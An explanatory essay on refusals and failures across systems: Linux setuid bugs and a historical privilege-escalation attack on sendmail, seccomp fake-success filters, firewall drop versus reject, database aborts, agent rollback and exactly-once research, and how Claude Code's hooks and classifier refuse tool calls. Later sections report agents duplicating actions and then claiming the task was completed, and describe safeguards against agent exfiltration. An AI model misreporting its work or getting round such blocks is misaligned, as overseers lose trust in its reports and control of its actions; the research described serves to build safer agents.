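In 2003, a change to Linux made `setuid` fail if the user already had the maximum number of processes, to stop servers from exceeding users' limits. But many programs didn't check whether `setuid` had worked, because their authors believed it couldn't fail for an administrator. When it did fail, the programs did the user's work with full administrator privileges. A user could cause this by starting enough processes to reach the limit.

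*move RLIMIT_NPROC check from set_user() to do_execve_common()* (Kulikov, 2011) moves the failure to a safer point. With this patch, `setuid` succeeds even if the user is over the process limit, and the kernel marks the process. When the process calls `execve`, the kernel checks the limit again. If the user is still over it, `execve` fails with EAGAIN, which means that the call might work later. By then the process has lost its administrator privileges, so a program that ignores the error can do much less harm. The kernel checks again because a process might sleep for days between the two calls, and the user might be under the limit by then.

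Checking the result isn't always enough either. Sendmail (2000) warned of a flaw in Linux versions up to 2.2.15 that let local users gain administrator privileges. Attackers could exploit it through programs such as sendmail, a mail server that started with administrator privileges no matter who launched it.

The flaw involved capabilities, which split an administrator's power into separate permissions, and the three user IDs that Linux keeps for a process. The *real* ID identifies who started it, the *effective* ID determines what it may do, and the *saved* ID is one it can switch back to. An attack went as follows:

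1. An ordinary user arranged for programs they launched to lack the capability to change user IDs freely, then launched sendmail.
2. Sendmail called `setuid` to become that user permanently. With the capability, this would have changed all three IDs.
3. Without it, the kernel followed the rule for unprivileged processes and changed only the effective ID. The saved ID still belonged to the administrator.
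4. The call returned success, because it had done what the rule for unprivileged processes required.

The process could therefore become administrator again. The advisory notes that checking the return value of `setuid` was "insufficient", because the call returned no error. Sendmail 8.10.2 instead checks that it has lost its privileges by trying to get them back with `setuid(0)`, where 0 is the administrator's ID. If that call succeeds, sendmail refuses to continue. The advisory still urged users to install Linux 2.2.16, because other programs had the same weakness.

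### Reporting success for a call that never ran

A seccomp filter can be written to make a blocked system call look successful. If it returns the errno action with an error number of 0, the kernel skips the call but reports success to the program. The `setuid` attack that the `no_new_privs` flag prevents relies on this, but the technique also has legitimate uses.

*Zero-consistency root emulation for unprivileged container image build* (Priedhorsky, Jennings and Phinney, 2024) describes an example in Charliecloud, the container software of Los Alamos National Laboratory. Users need to build container images on the laboratory's supercomputers, but the laboratory can't give them administrator privileges. The package managers that install software in an image assume they have those privileges. When a user tried to install OpenSSH in an image based on CentOS 7, the build failed because the package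 manager wasn't allowed to change a file's owner.

Charliecloud's filter fakes success for 29 system calls. Seven change file ownership and 19 change users, groups or capabilities. Two more, `mknod` and `mknodat`, create special files. The filter fakes these only when they would create a device file, which needs privileges, and otherwise lets them run. The last is `kexec_load`, which loads a new kernel to restart into. Builds don't need it, so Charliecloud calls it to test that the filter is working.

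With the filter in place, the OpenSSH installation succeeds. So did almost all the other builds the developers tried, although every file still belongs to the user who ran the build. Package managers request ownership changes, but most never check whether they happened. Faking `setuid` is also far less dangerous here than in the attack, because the process only appears to be an administrator inside the container and has no real administrator privileges to keep by mistake.

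The filter's pretence of success fails when a program checks what happened. Debian's package manager, `apt`, gives up its privileges before downloading anything, then verifies that they are gone; a similar check was added to sendmail. Under the filter, `apt` still has its privileges, so it stops. Charliecloud works around this by detecting `apt` in the build instructions and adding an option that disables the privilege drop. Builds that trigger certain systemd scripts or run `unminimize` also fail, but Priedhorsky and colleagues regard these failures as implementation problems they could solve.

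An older tool, `fakeroot`, avoids many such contradictions by recording what it has faked. *Minimizing privilege for building HPC containers* (2021) explains that when a program changes a file's owner, `fakeroot` reports success and records the new owner. If the program later looks up the file's owner, `fakeroot` makes the real call and substitutes the recorded owner in the result. The tool has to be available inside the container and keep its records in files or a background process, and some versions don't work with programs that include their own copy of the C library. Charliecloud's filter is simpler. It needs about 150 lines of C and keeps no such records. Its developers have considered recording only user and group IDs, which would let `apt` run without the workaround.

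Some false successes are undetectable while the program runs. On a Fedora mailing list in 2018, a contributor signing as Zbyszek suggested speeding up package builds with a systemd-nspawn filter that returns 0 for `sync` and `fsync`, the calls programs use to make sure their data has reached the disk. Returning an error wouldn't work, because a well-written program checks the result of `fsync` and would report a failed write. With a false success, the build continues normally, and other programs can still read the files from memory. But if the machine loses power, files that the build had marked as safely stored may be incomplete or missing, so the filter suits only builds that can be rerun from the start.

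## Should a firewall drop traffic silently or reject it openly?

Unless the kernel kills the program, a refused system call returns a result, even if it's a false success. A firewall can instead discard a packet without replying. The sender, usually a different computer, then can't tell whether a firewall discarded the packet or it got lost on the way.

Specialists disagree about whether a firewall should drop a forbidden packet silently or reject it with an error. *Linux Firewalls, Third Edition* (Suehring and Ziegler, 2005) calls dropping "almost always the better choice". *Simple Security in IPv6 Gateway CPE* (Woodyatt, 2011), a set of recommendations for home internet gateways, concludes that for one network protocol, dropping "provides no measurable security".

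### What the sender observes

Much internet traffic uses TCP, the Transmission Control Protocol. To open a connection, the client sends a packet called a SYN to a numbered port on the server. If a program is listening on that port, the server accepts and the client confirms. Otherwise, the server returns a *reset*, a TCP packet that ends the attempt.

A firewall can send a reset of its own, as if the port were closed. It can also send a "destination unreachable" message through ICMP, the Internet Control Message Protocol, which routers and hosts use to report delivery problems. A code number in the message gives the reason. Code 13, "communication administratively prohibited", means that a filter blocked the packet. The message also includes the discarded packet's header and at least the first eight bytes of its contents, so the sender can work out which connection failed.

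The table shows what happens when a Linux program tries to open a TCP connection over IPv4, the older version of the internet protocol.

| Firewall's response | Error the program gets | When the attempt ends |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | "Connection timed out" | After about two minutes |
| TCP reset | "Connection refused" | After one round trip |
| ICMP code 3, port unreachable | "Connection refused" | After one round trip |
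| ICMP code 13, administratively prohibited | "No route to host" | After one round trip |
| ICMP code 1, host unreachable | "No route to host" | After one round trip on older kernels, about two minutes on newer ones |

An administrator who rejects traffic with ICMP code 13, "communication administratively prohibited", may still mislead the user. Over IPv4, the Linux kernel translates that code into EHOSTUNREACH, the same error it uses for a host that can't be reached, and its message, "No route to host", suggests a routing fault. Over IPv6, the equivalent refusal produces EACCES, "Permission denied".

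Linux used to translate two IPv6 error codes for policy refusals into EPROTO, a protocol error, until a kernel patch by Bohac added handling for them. When Firefox received EPROTO, it failed to try a site's other addresses, including IPv4 ones that might have worked. As with `clone3` in containers, the wrong error number stopped a program from using an alternative that wasn't forbidden.

Programs that use UDP, a simpler protocol with no opening exchange, depend even more on an explicit rejection. When a firewall drops a UDP packet, the kernel has no connection attempt to time out, so the program waits until whatever timeout its author chose.

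### What the standards require

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes the internet's technical standards. In these documents, MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD a strong recommendation and MAY an option. The standard for hosts, the computers at either end of a connection, is the IETF's *RFC1122* (1989). It divides "unreachable" errors into two kinds:

- *Hard errors* (codes 2 to 4) include "port unreachable". TCP SHOULD abort the connection when it receives one.
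- *Soft errors* (codes 0, 1 and 5) include "host unreachable". They may come from a brief routing problem, so TCP MUST NOT abort the connection.

For decades, Linux broke the rule on soft errors by giving up on a connection if a soft error arrived while it was still opening. *TCP's Reaction to Soft Errors* (Gont, 2009) dates this behaviour to Linux 2.0.0 in 1996, and a kernel developer quoted it in a message that Cardwell (2024) answers in *ICMP_PARAMETERPROB and ICMP_TIME_EXCEEDED during connect*. Gont describes the practice as non-standard but widespread, and says it is meant to avoid long delays. For example, a computer may have IPv6 switched on while its network supports only IPv4. If it tries the IPv6 address first, it has to give up on that address before it tries the IPv4 one.

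Kernel developers merged a correction in November 2023 but withdrew it after it caused trouble for Vagrant, a tool for managing virtual machines. Dumazet (2024), in *tcp*, resubmitted it in April 2024 with a fix for the underlying problem. With this patch, a client that receives "host unreachable" keeps trying, so rejecting packets with that code no longer spares people the wait. Code 13 still ends the attempt at once because Linux treats it as a hard error. The 1989 standard doesn't classify code 13, which didn't exist yet.

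*Requirements for IP Version 4 Routers* (Baker, 1995) allows a router that filters packets to either drop them silently or reject them with an error. The router MUST be able to discard packets silently. It SHOULD also be able to send an error, preferably with code 13, and let the administrator choose whether to send it for each combination of addresses, protocol and port. The standard introduced code 13. The host standard already had codes 9 and 10 for prohibited networks and hosts, but these were intended for encryption devices at US military agencies. Under another part of the router standard, reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Destination Unreachable*, a router MAY have a setting that suppresses code 13 altogether.

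Dropping traffic silently is harder to reconcile with the standard when the firewall runs on a host. The IETF recommends that a host send "port unreachable" when a UDP packet arrives for a port that no program is using, and a firewall that silently drops the packet prevents that reply.

In some cases, however, the standards forbid an answer. A host must not send an ICMP error in response to another ICMP error, since two machines could then exchange errors forever. It also must not send one in response to a packet addressed to every machine on a network. Otherwise, one packet to an unused port could make all of them send errors at once, and according to the host standard, the collisions on a large network could stop traffic for a second or more. Routers have an optional check for forged source addresses, which tests whether a packet arrived from the direction in which the router would send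 a reply. If the packet fails, the router MUST discard it silently, since the supposed sender probably never sent it.

### What silence costs an honest sender

A client that gets no answer assumes that its opening packet may have gone missing, so it sends another. Linux traditionally waits one second before the first resend and doubles the wait each time. With the default of six resends, the waits before them add up to:

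1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 seconds

The client then waits another 64 seconds for an answer to the last packet, and the attempt fails after 127 seconds.

Newer Linux kernels make their early retries sooner. Morley (2023), in *tcp*, added a setting that makes the first few waits between retries equal, with four equal waits by default. The change took effect in Linux 6.5, according to the notes page *Number of retries*. The four waits are added to the old schedule, so the client now resends its opening packet ten times.

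| | Before Linux 6.5 | Since Linux 6.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Waits before each resend, in seconds | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 |
| Time of each resend, in seconds | 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, 63 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 11, 19, 35, 67 |
| Attempt fails after | 127 seconds | 131 seconds |

Morley's reason for the patch was that quick resends help routers find a working path sooner when a link fails. Apple's systems had used a similar schedule for over a decade. As a side effect, when a firewall drops a client's packets, the client now sends eleven instead of seven and waits four seconds longer before failing.

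A rejection ends the attempt in one round trip, the time for the packet to reach the firewall and the answer to return. If that takes 50 milliseconds, a drop makes the client wait about 2,600 times as long, or roughly 130 seconds. Many programs set a shorter limit of their own. The host standard requires TCP to keep resending an opening packet for at least three minutes. Linux came close to that before version 3.7, when five resends took about 180 seconds, according to the Linux man-pages. The current default falls short of the three-minute minimum, according to a comment in the newer kernel code.

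The delay matters most when a program has alternatives to try. If a service has two addresses and a firewall drops packets to the first, a program that tries them in order may wait 131 seconds before contacting the second. If the firewall rejected the packets instead, the user would hardly notice the delay.

Silence also makes the cause harder to find. A dropped packet has the same symptom as a server that is switched off, a broken link or a mistyped address. Suppose the reporting agent's host allows an upload to the outside file-sharing site, but the company's firewall drops the packets. The upload tool times out, just as it did when the internal document server had a fault. Neither the agent nor its manager can tell from this that a policy blocked the second upload, and retrying, which is sensible after a fault, is useless here. (Researchers have also hidden refusals from agents deliberately,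 to measure the effect.)

Dropping ICMP errors can do worse damage, because it may break connections the firewall permits. Network links differ in the largest packet they can carry. A sender can discover the limit by marking its packets "don't fragment", which forbids routers to split them. A router that can't pass on a large packet discards it and returns an ICMP error, and the sender switches to smaller packets. If a firewall drops that error, the sender gets no signal to switch. Small packets still arrive, so a connection may open normally and then hang when somebody transfers a file.

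Freed (2000), in *Behavior of and Requirements for Internet Firewalls*, calls these failures "black holes" and says that a firewall which lets such packets out must let the resulting errors back in. Freed accepts that a site may block any traffic it considers illegitimate, but objects to breaking legitimate traffic by accident. Freed also argues that this harms security, because people work around firewalls that get in their way, and some firewalls stay in use only because somebody has essentially disabled them. The container users did much the same when they turned off seccomp to get `clone3` working.

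### What silence hides from a prober

Donald Smith argues for dropping traffic silently in *Silent Drop vs Reject Firewall rules*, an article for the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks on the internet. "Why tell the bad guy what you're blocking?" Smith asks. Smith concedes that dropping traffic silently breaks some standards, but wouldn't buy a firewall that can't do it.

Attackers often begin by scanning, which means sending packets to many ports to find out which services a machine offers. For TCP, a drop conceals less than Smith's question suggests. Without a firewall, a prober who sends an opening packet can expect one of three results:

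- The host accepts the connection because a program is listening.
- The host returns a reset because nothing is listening.
- A router returns "host unreachable" because there is no host at that address.

Silence doesn't match any of these, so it suggests that a filter is discarding the packets. It isn't proof, because packets get lost and some networks suppress "host unreachable" errors. If a network suppresses those errors and also drops everything sent to a machine, a prober can't tell that machine from an unused address. But a public web server has to accept connections on at least one port, so a prober knows that the machine exists and that something is filtering its silent ports.

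A reset may hide the filter better than silence does, because it looks like the answer from an ordinary closed port. Code 13 reveals that a filter is there. The prober learns that it can't connect in all three cases.

The case for dropping is stronger with UDP. Many UDP services ignore packets they don't understand, so an open port may not answer, while a closed one returns a "port unreachable" error. Scanning programs therefore assume a UDP port is open unless they get an error. If a firewall rejects packets to all but a few ports, a prober can identify those few by the missing errors, which Smith calls reverse mapping. If the firewall drops the packets instead, blocked and open ports look alike. A prober can still send each port a request in the format of the service it expects there, and a real service may answer, but this takes more work.

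Supporters of dropping also point out that it slows scans down. LinuxSecurity's *Firewalling*, a short summary of an older article, notes that an error gives scanning software a definite answer, which makes it easier to try thousands of ports in quick succession. The effect depends almost entirely on how the attacker wrote the scanner. Suppose a firewall drops packets to 1,000 ports:

- A scanner that lets Linux open one connection at a time and waits for each to fail needs 131,000 seconds, or about 36 hours.
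- If it gives up on each port after one second, it needs less than 17 minutes.
- If it also tries 100 ports at once, it needs ten seconds.

Specialised scanners create their own packets, send them without waiting for replies, and match up whatever answers arrive. Silently dropping traffic therefore delays competent scanners very little. It greatly delays the crudest scanners, but it also imposes the full delay on ordinary programs that use the operating system's defaults.

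According to LinuxSecurity, dropping traffic also makes some scans easier to detect. A client that gets an error usually stops after one packet, while one that gets no answer sends several, so a scan leaves more traces in the log when the firewall drops its packets. This too applies mainly to scanners that rely on the operating system to resend packets. An administrator who rejects traffic can get most of the same benefit by logging rejected packets and looking for one address that tries many ports.

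### Answers to forged addresses

Smith's first argument for dropping traffic silently is that a firewall that sends no replies can't be used in a *reflection attack*. In this attack, the attacker sends packets to many machines and forges the victim's address as the source, so all the replies go to the victim.

The most damaging attacks of this kind also use *amplification*, in which a small request produces a much larger answer. Rejections provide little amplification. A minimal TCP opening packet and a reset are both 40 bytes long, so the victim receives no more data than the attacker sent. An ICMP error is at least 56 bytes: two 20-byte IP headers, an 8-byte ICMP header and 8 bytes of the original contents. It may be longer if the firewall quotes more of the packet. The attacker could do nearly as much damage by sending the packets to the victim directly, but reflection makes the traffic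 harder to block because it comes from many uninvolved machines.

Rejections can also use up the defender's bandwidth. Suehring and Ziegler first argue that an error response doubles the traffic, and that most of the packets a firewall discards are malicious anyway. On a home or small-office connection with much slower uploads than downloads, responses to a flood of packets could fill the upload capacity even when the flood doesn't fill the download capacity. Limiting the number of errors per second solves this problem while still letting the firewall send some.

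Rejecting traffic openly can help a server that is the victim of forged packets. Suppose an attacker sends the server opening packets that give an address on your network as the source. The server sends its acceptance to your network, which never asked for a connection. If your firewall drops the acceptance, a Linux server resends it five times and keeps the half-open connection for 63 seconds, according to the kernel documentation in Bergmann's patch, *tcp*. If your firewall sends a reset instead, the server can discard the connection after one round trip. LinuxSecurity considers this the main advantage of rejecting, because the errors alert the victim that something is wrong and the attacker would have to cut your network off to stop them.

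Smith's article discusses a then-recent discovery that attackers could also make a computer abort a genuine connection by forging an ICMP error. Many networks responded by blocking some incoming ICMP errors, so a firewall's rejection may never reach the sender. Smith treats this as a reason not to bother with rejections, but they still save a wait for the senders who receive them, and the other senders are no worse off than if the firewall had dropped their packets.

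### Reject inside, drop outside

Many administrators reject forbidden traffic from their own organisation but drop it when it comes from the internet. Two of Smith's colleagues at the SANS Internet Storm Center support versions of this in the same article. Johannes Ullrich favours rejecting forbidden outbound connections from internal machines, because the errors make faults easier to diagnose and the cause is more often a mistake than malice. Swa Frantzen drops traffic from the "bad" side and rejects traffic from the "good" side, and notes that these aren't always the outside and the inside. Frantzen also lets network administrators' machines run connection tests through the firewall, so that colleagues don't blame it for every problem.

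The compromise makes sense because dropping hurts honest senders more than attackers, so the harm depends on how many of the refused packets come from honest senders. If 900 of 1,000 refused connection attempts come from colleagues' misconfigured programs, and all the clients use the Linux defaults, dropping can waste nearly 33 hours of waiting in total, plus the time people spend looking for the cause. If only ten come from honest senders, the total wait is about 22 minutes, and rejecting would mean sending 990 answers to scanners and forged addresses. On the internet side, the better argument for dropping is that few people would benefit from an answer, since secrecy adds little, at least for TCP.

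Internal machines can't always be trusted, and malware on an office computer gets the same quick rejections as a colleague's program. Silently dropping its traffic wouldn't slow competent malware much, though, so recording refusals and investigating unusual ones is more useful than withholding the errors.

An administrator who wants to help honest senders on the internet can reject a limited number of forbidden packets and drop the rest. With the Linux firewall, this takes two rules. The first rejects forbidden packets up to a set rate, such as ten per second, and the second drops any above that rate. A person who mistypes a port number on a quiet day gets an immediate error, and during a flood the firewall sends at most ten errors per second. But an honest sender who makes a mistake during the flood will probably get no answer.

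At a home gateway, the outside sender may well be welcome. For example, two people's computers, each behind its own gateway, may try to connect directly by sending each other an opening packet at about the same time. Each gateway admits the incoming packet once its own computer has sent one out. If a packet arrives before then, an immediate rejection could end an attempt that was about to succeed. For SCTP, a less common alternative to TCP, Woodyatt therefore recommends that the gateway wait at least six seconds and send "administratively prohibited" only if no matching packet has gone out by then.

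## What does a database undo when it aborts a transaction?

A database can undo changes to its own data as long as they belong to a transaction that hasn't finished, whereas a firewall can't take back packets it has already let through. A program opens a transaction with BEGIN, then reads and changes rows. COMMIT makes all the changes permanent and visible to other users, and ROLLBACK discards them all, as an abort does.

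### Two doctors on call

A database can abort a transaction even when the program running it did nothing wrong. *Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL* (Ports and Grittner, 2012) gives the example of an on-call list that must always contain at least one doctor. A program takes a doctor off the list only if it counts at least two. Alice and Bob are the only doctors on call, and both ask at the same time to be taken off.

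| Step | Alice's session | Bob's session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Counts two doctors on call | |
| 2 | | Counts two doctors on call |
| 3 | Takes Alice off call | |
| 4 | | Takes Bob off call |
| 5 | Commits | |
| 6 | | Tries to commit, gets an error, and the database undoes step 4 |

Either session would have been correct on its own, but together they would have left nobody on call. Locking the changed rows doesn't help, because the sessions change different rows. PostgreSQL detects the conflict only in its strictest mode, *serializable*, which guarantees a result that the transactions could have produced by running one after another. Each session read the old version of a row that the other changed, so each would have to run before the other, which is impossible.

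PostgreSQL lets the first session commit and aborts the second, although no one has programmed the rule about doctors into it. When Bob's program runs again, it counts only one doctor on call, so it leaves Bob on call.

The check produces false positives because PostgreSQL aborts a transaction when a conflict is possible, without proving that one occurred. In Ports and Grittner's benchmarks, serializable mode reduced performance by less than 7% compared with snapshot isolation, the next strictest mode. Even so, *Aurora DSQL* (2026), which describes a newer Amazon database that offers only snapshot isolation, reports that few customers of Amazon's Aurora databases choose serializable mode in production. Under snapshot isolation, both doctors go off call and neither program gets an error, unless a developer has made the programs lock the rows they read.

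### Which errors are worth a retry?

Bob's program gets error code 40001 and a hint that the transaction might succeed if retried. The table shows how a program should react to this code and five others. The names come from PostgreSQL's list of error codes and Fujitsu's copy of it.

| Code | Name | Sensible reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 40001 | serialization_failure | Rerun the whole transaction |
| 40P01 | deadlock_detected | Usually rerun the whole transaction |
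| 23505 | unique_violation | Rerun only if another session may have just taken the same value |
| 42501 | insufficient_privilege | Don't retry until somebody grants the privilege |
| 25P02 | in_failed_sql_transaction | Roll back, then deal with the earlier error |
| 40003 | statement_completion_unknown | Find out whether the statement took effect |

A program can therefore use the code alone to distinguish a conflict that will probably pass from a lasting refusal. The database CockroachDB also uses 40001 to signal that a transaction should be rerun, according to Cockroach Labs' *Transaction Retry Error Reference*.

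A rerun has to include the logic that chose the commands and their values. If Bob's program only resent "take Bob off call", the on-call list would end up empty. The database receives the commands but not the logic that produced them, and PostgreSQL's *Serialization Failure Handling* gives this as the reason the server doesn't retry automatically.

A retried transaction may well end differently. In an example from the PostgreSQL Wiki's *SSI*, a customer has two accounts with $500 each, and the bank allows withdrawals up to the combined total. The customer tries to withdraw $900 from each account at the same time. Both sessions read a total of $1,000 and proceed, but only one commits, and PostgreSQL aborts the other with error 40001. When the aborted session retries, it reads balances of −$400 and $500, so the bank's rule now forbids the withdrawal. According to the wiki, programs should also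 ignore anything that a failed transaction read.

Other errors leave the transaction open but unusable. PostgreSQL rejects every further command with error 25P02 until the program rolls back, and a COMMIT at this point causes a rollback. A program that ignores the error therefore can't accidentally save only part of its work. By contrast, programs that ignored a failed `setuid` kept running with administrator privileges.

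A program can avoid losing a whole transaction to one error by setting *savepoints*, markers inside the transaction that it can roll back to. Suppose it imports 500 invoices in one transaction, and the 312th has an invoice number that is already in the database. Without savepoints, the error would also undo the 311 imports before it. If the program sets a savepoint before each invoice, it can roll back to the latest one, skip the bad invoice and continue. Savepoints don't help with a serialization failure, after which the program must rerun the whole transaction.

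### Work outside the database

An abort undoes only the changes made in the database. If Bob's program had emailed the ward before trying to commit, the ward would still believe Bob was off call.

In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a weaker kind of undo in their paper *Sagas*. A saga splits a long transaction into short ones that commit separately, and pairs each with a *compensating action* that reverses its effect as far as possible. If the fourth transaction fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the third, second and first, in that order.

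A compensating action is a new operation, so it needs its own permission and can fail. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a compensating action can delete a draft but can't retract a message that somebody has received. Some reversals also cost money, such as cancelling a hotel room for a fee. Because each step of a saga commits immediately, other people may act on its result before the compensation runs.

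*POLAR* (2026) describes two of several systems that have brought sagas to agents. SagaLLM, from 2025, has a language model write the compensating actions while it plans the task, and runs them in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS has a separate undo agent that keeps a stack of the actions taken. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works on long-running agents.

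### Holding back what can't be undone

An agent host can avoid the need for compensation by delaying outside actions until the rest of the work has succeeded. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, divide tool calls into three classes:

- *Reversible* calls, such as a refundable booking, run immediately. If the transaction aborts, Atomix runs their compensating actions.
- *Bufferable* calls, such as writing a local file, wait until the transaction commits.
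- *Irreversible* calls, such as sending an email, also wait. The agent gets a reply that the email is in the queue.

The researchers tested this with 500 emails that should not have been sent because something else in the transaction failed. Without transactions, all 500 went out. With compensating actions alone, 400 did, and when the host restored a checkpoint and repeated the calls, 200 did. Atomix sent none of them, and it delivered all 500 valid emails in a matching test. Two older techniques also stopped every invalid email, but only after the researchers wrote special code for the email tool.

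Atomix depends on each tool being labelled correctly. When the researchers deliberately put the email tool in the wrong class, 300 of the 500 invalid emails went out. Delaying emails until the transaction commits also has limits. If a transaction ends by sending two emails and the second fails permanently, the first has already been sent, and Mohammadi and colleagues note that no host can prevent this without help from the services involved. An agent that needs a reply to its email also has to commit before it can continue.

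Waiting until the end also lets the host check the task as a whole. Suppose an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log, and posts the summary to a chat channel. Each step looks reasonable, but the last one may publish the key. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) keeps the agent's file changes in a separate copy and its outgoing messages in an outbox. It records which results each later action used, checks the whole chain, and then either commits everything or discards it.

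Chen and colleagues wrote 45 workflows that each led to a forbidden effect. Cordon stopped all 45 before the effect occurred. Existing kinds of defence stopped 14, but the researchers tried each of the nine kinds on only five workflows, so the comparison is not fully direct. Cordon took a median of 4.17 milliseconds to undo local changes. Because it decides late, one forbidden step can make the agent lose the whole task's work, as an error does in a database transaction without savepoints.

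### When nobody knows whether the call ran

A held-back action can still go wrong when the host releases it, because the service may carry out the request but its reply may get lost. When the reporting agent's upload to the internal server timed out, for example, the file may already have arrived. Uploading it again is probably harmless, but repeating a payment could send the money twice.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) studied such cases in 25,930 runs with nine models and simulated services for billing, email and other work. The agents had instructions to do everything exactly once. When a service had carried out a request and only the reply was missing, the six strongest models repeated the action in only 0.5% of runs, because they nearly always checked before retrying. When the request took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it, they repeated the action in 56% of runs,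 because they checked too early, found nothing, and sent it again. In 90% of all runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

Li proves that checking alone can't solve this. Suppose an agent always notices when a request is lost, and finishes the job within a time *T* by sending it again. Now suppose the request is slow instead, and takes effect later than *T* plus the delay before new entries show up in the service's records. Until then, every check gives the same result as if the request were lost, so the agent sends it again and the action happens twice. Waiting works only if the agent knows the longest possible delay. In tests with delays of up to two hours, agents whose host made them wait an hour before checking still failed in 16% of runs.

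The remedy is an *idempotency key*, a label that the client attaches to a request. The service carries out at most one request per key and answers any repeat with the original result. When Li made keys available for every action that needed one, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key after a slow request caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1". The host can prevent both mistakes by assigning the keys itself.

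Agents also caused fewer duplicates when they couldn't look up their actions afterwards. For actions without keys, the six strongest models duplicated 13% of those they couldn't look up, compared with 28% of those they could look up in fully current records. The models usually asked a human operator, who knew the answer, when they had no records to search, but when they had records they trusted a search that couldn't show requests still on their way.

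Many services don't accept keys, so the host needs a rule for calls that may or may not have run. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, describe an enforcement point that treats them as possibly done:

1. Before an approved call runs, LEANGUARD records a reservation for it.
2. Afterwards it records the outcome as successful, failed or unknown.
3. If the outcome is unknown, the reservation stays in place, along with any quota the call used. LEANGUARD doesn't retry the call automatically.

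For example, if an agent may refund up to $100 and a $60 refund times out, only $40 remains. A second $60 refund would break the limit if the first had gone through. Cordon has a similar rule for messages it may have sent before a crash, and *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) keeps uncertain spending charged to an agent's budget. *RetryBench* (2026), a test of how models handle timeouts, marks an unjustified retry as a mistake even if it causes no duplicate.

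With this caution, a necessary action may never happen. An agent that knows what to check can often do better than stop. Zhu and colleagues compared how well agents finished a task after an unclear result, with and without a planning program's advice on the next step. Both groups got the same evidence, and the same check blocked unsafe actions. Agents with the advice reached a completion that the evidence confirmed in 30 of 58 cases, against 9 without it. However, the planner had a full list of the ways each service might behave, which a real host seldom has. In a separate test without language models, simpler rules finished as many tasks as the planner did.

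### Does the model forget the failed attempt?

Tool results stay in an agent's prompt, so the record of a failed attempt remains after the host restores the data, unless the host also removes that record. According to *Safe to Resume?* (2026), the coding agent Cline lets users restore the files, the conversation or both, while Hermes restores the files and adjusts only the latest turn of the conversation.

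*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this matters. Its system saves the files and conversation each time the model makes a decision. An agent that gets stuck can choose an earlier checkpoint and write a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the files and conversation from that checkpoint and adds the note to the prompt. The researchers tested it with GPT-5.4 on 82 engineering tasks, and also tested it with one part removed at a time.

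| What happens when the agent gets stuck | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| It carries on without rewinding | 62.2% |
| AgentRewind restores files and conversation and adds a note | 87.8% |
| The same, but the conversation stays as it was | 65.9% |
| The same, but without the note | 51.2% |
| The same, but the files stay as they were | 43.9% |

Two of the partial versions did worse than not rewinding. If only the conversation is rewound, the prompt describes files that have since changed. If both the files and the conversation are rewound but there is no note, the agent can repeat its mistake.

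Returning to a checkpoint can be better than restarting a task completely, much as rolling back to a savepoint can be better than rolling back a whole transaction. In one task, an agent had repaired a software library, then ran a tool with the wrong setting and overwrote six deliberately damaged test files. An agent that carried on after the mistake recreated damaged files, but they didn't match the originals. Another restarted from the beginning 26 times, losing its repairs each time, and never met all the requirements. With AgentRewind, the agent went back to just before the mistake, kept the repairs and finished the task.

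These failures were mistakes in the work, and a policy denial adds a complication. If the host removes a refused call from the conversation, it also removes the refusal, and the agent may propose the same call again. The note therefore has to record what the enforcement point refused. (What else a denial should tell the agent is a separate question, which LEANGUARD's developers also tested.)

Rerunning an agent is also less predictable than rerunning Bob's program, which changes its decision only if the data has changed. When Li ran the same model twice in the same situation, its first action after a timeout was the same in 82% of pairs. Repeating an agent's earlier steps could therefore produce a different email, not just a duplicate. AgentRewind avoids this for the steps before the checkpoint by copying their results from its log instead of rerunning the steps.

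It can't do the same for later steps. If the agent sent an email after the checkpoint, rewinding removes the email from the conversation but not from the recipient's inbox. Unless the note mentions the email, the agent has no record of sending it and may send it again. A host that rewinds a conversation should therefore add its own list of the outside actions taken since the checkpoint, including any whose outcome is unknown.

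## What does an agent receive when its tool call is refused?

In most agent products, the model receives a refusal as a tool result, in place of the call's output. It ranges from the name of a rule to several sentences of instructions. Vendors often revise how refusals work. When Anthropic described auto mode in March 2026, Claude Code ended a run after repeated blocks if there was no person to ask. By November, according to Anthropic's guide to permission modes, it continued such a run without the blocked action.

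### How Claude Code refuses a call

Claude Code has three main ways to refuse a call before it runs:

- *Deny rules* match particular tools or commands and apply in every permission mode.
- *Hooks* are programs that a developer installs to run at set points, such as before each tool call.
- In auto mode, a second model called the *classifier* reviews most actions that the rules don't settle. Auto mode became the default on four plans in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, and later versions start interactive sessions in it on every plan.

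A hook sends the host a decision and a reason. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a hook protects files named `.env`, where developers often keep passwords. If Claude tries to write to one, the hook returns the decision "deny" and the reason "Cannot modify .env files". The host blocks the write and gives Claude the reason. According to Anthropic's hooks reference, a hook can also refuse by exiting with code 2, and Claude then receives whatever the hook wrote to its error output. If several hooks return different decisions, a denial takes precedence, much as the least permissive action does among seccomp filters.

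A refusal from the classifier usually contains less. In most sessions, Claude receives the name of the rule that the action matched, such as `[Data Exfiltration]`, instead of a written explanation. If the reporting agent got that label after trying to upload the monthly report, it could tell what kind of rule the upload had matched, but not whether the problem was the file or the site. In the March version, the instruction to find a safer path also included a request not to try to work around the block.

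Some refusals include the condition that the call failed to meet. A delete command that builds its path from a variable can remove far more than its author intended if the variable is empty. When Claude Code stops such a command, its message identifies the command and explains how to rewrite it so that the shell stops if the variable has no value.

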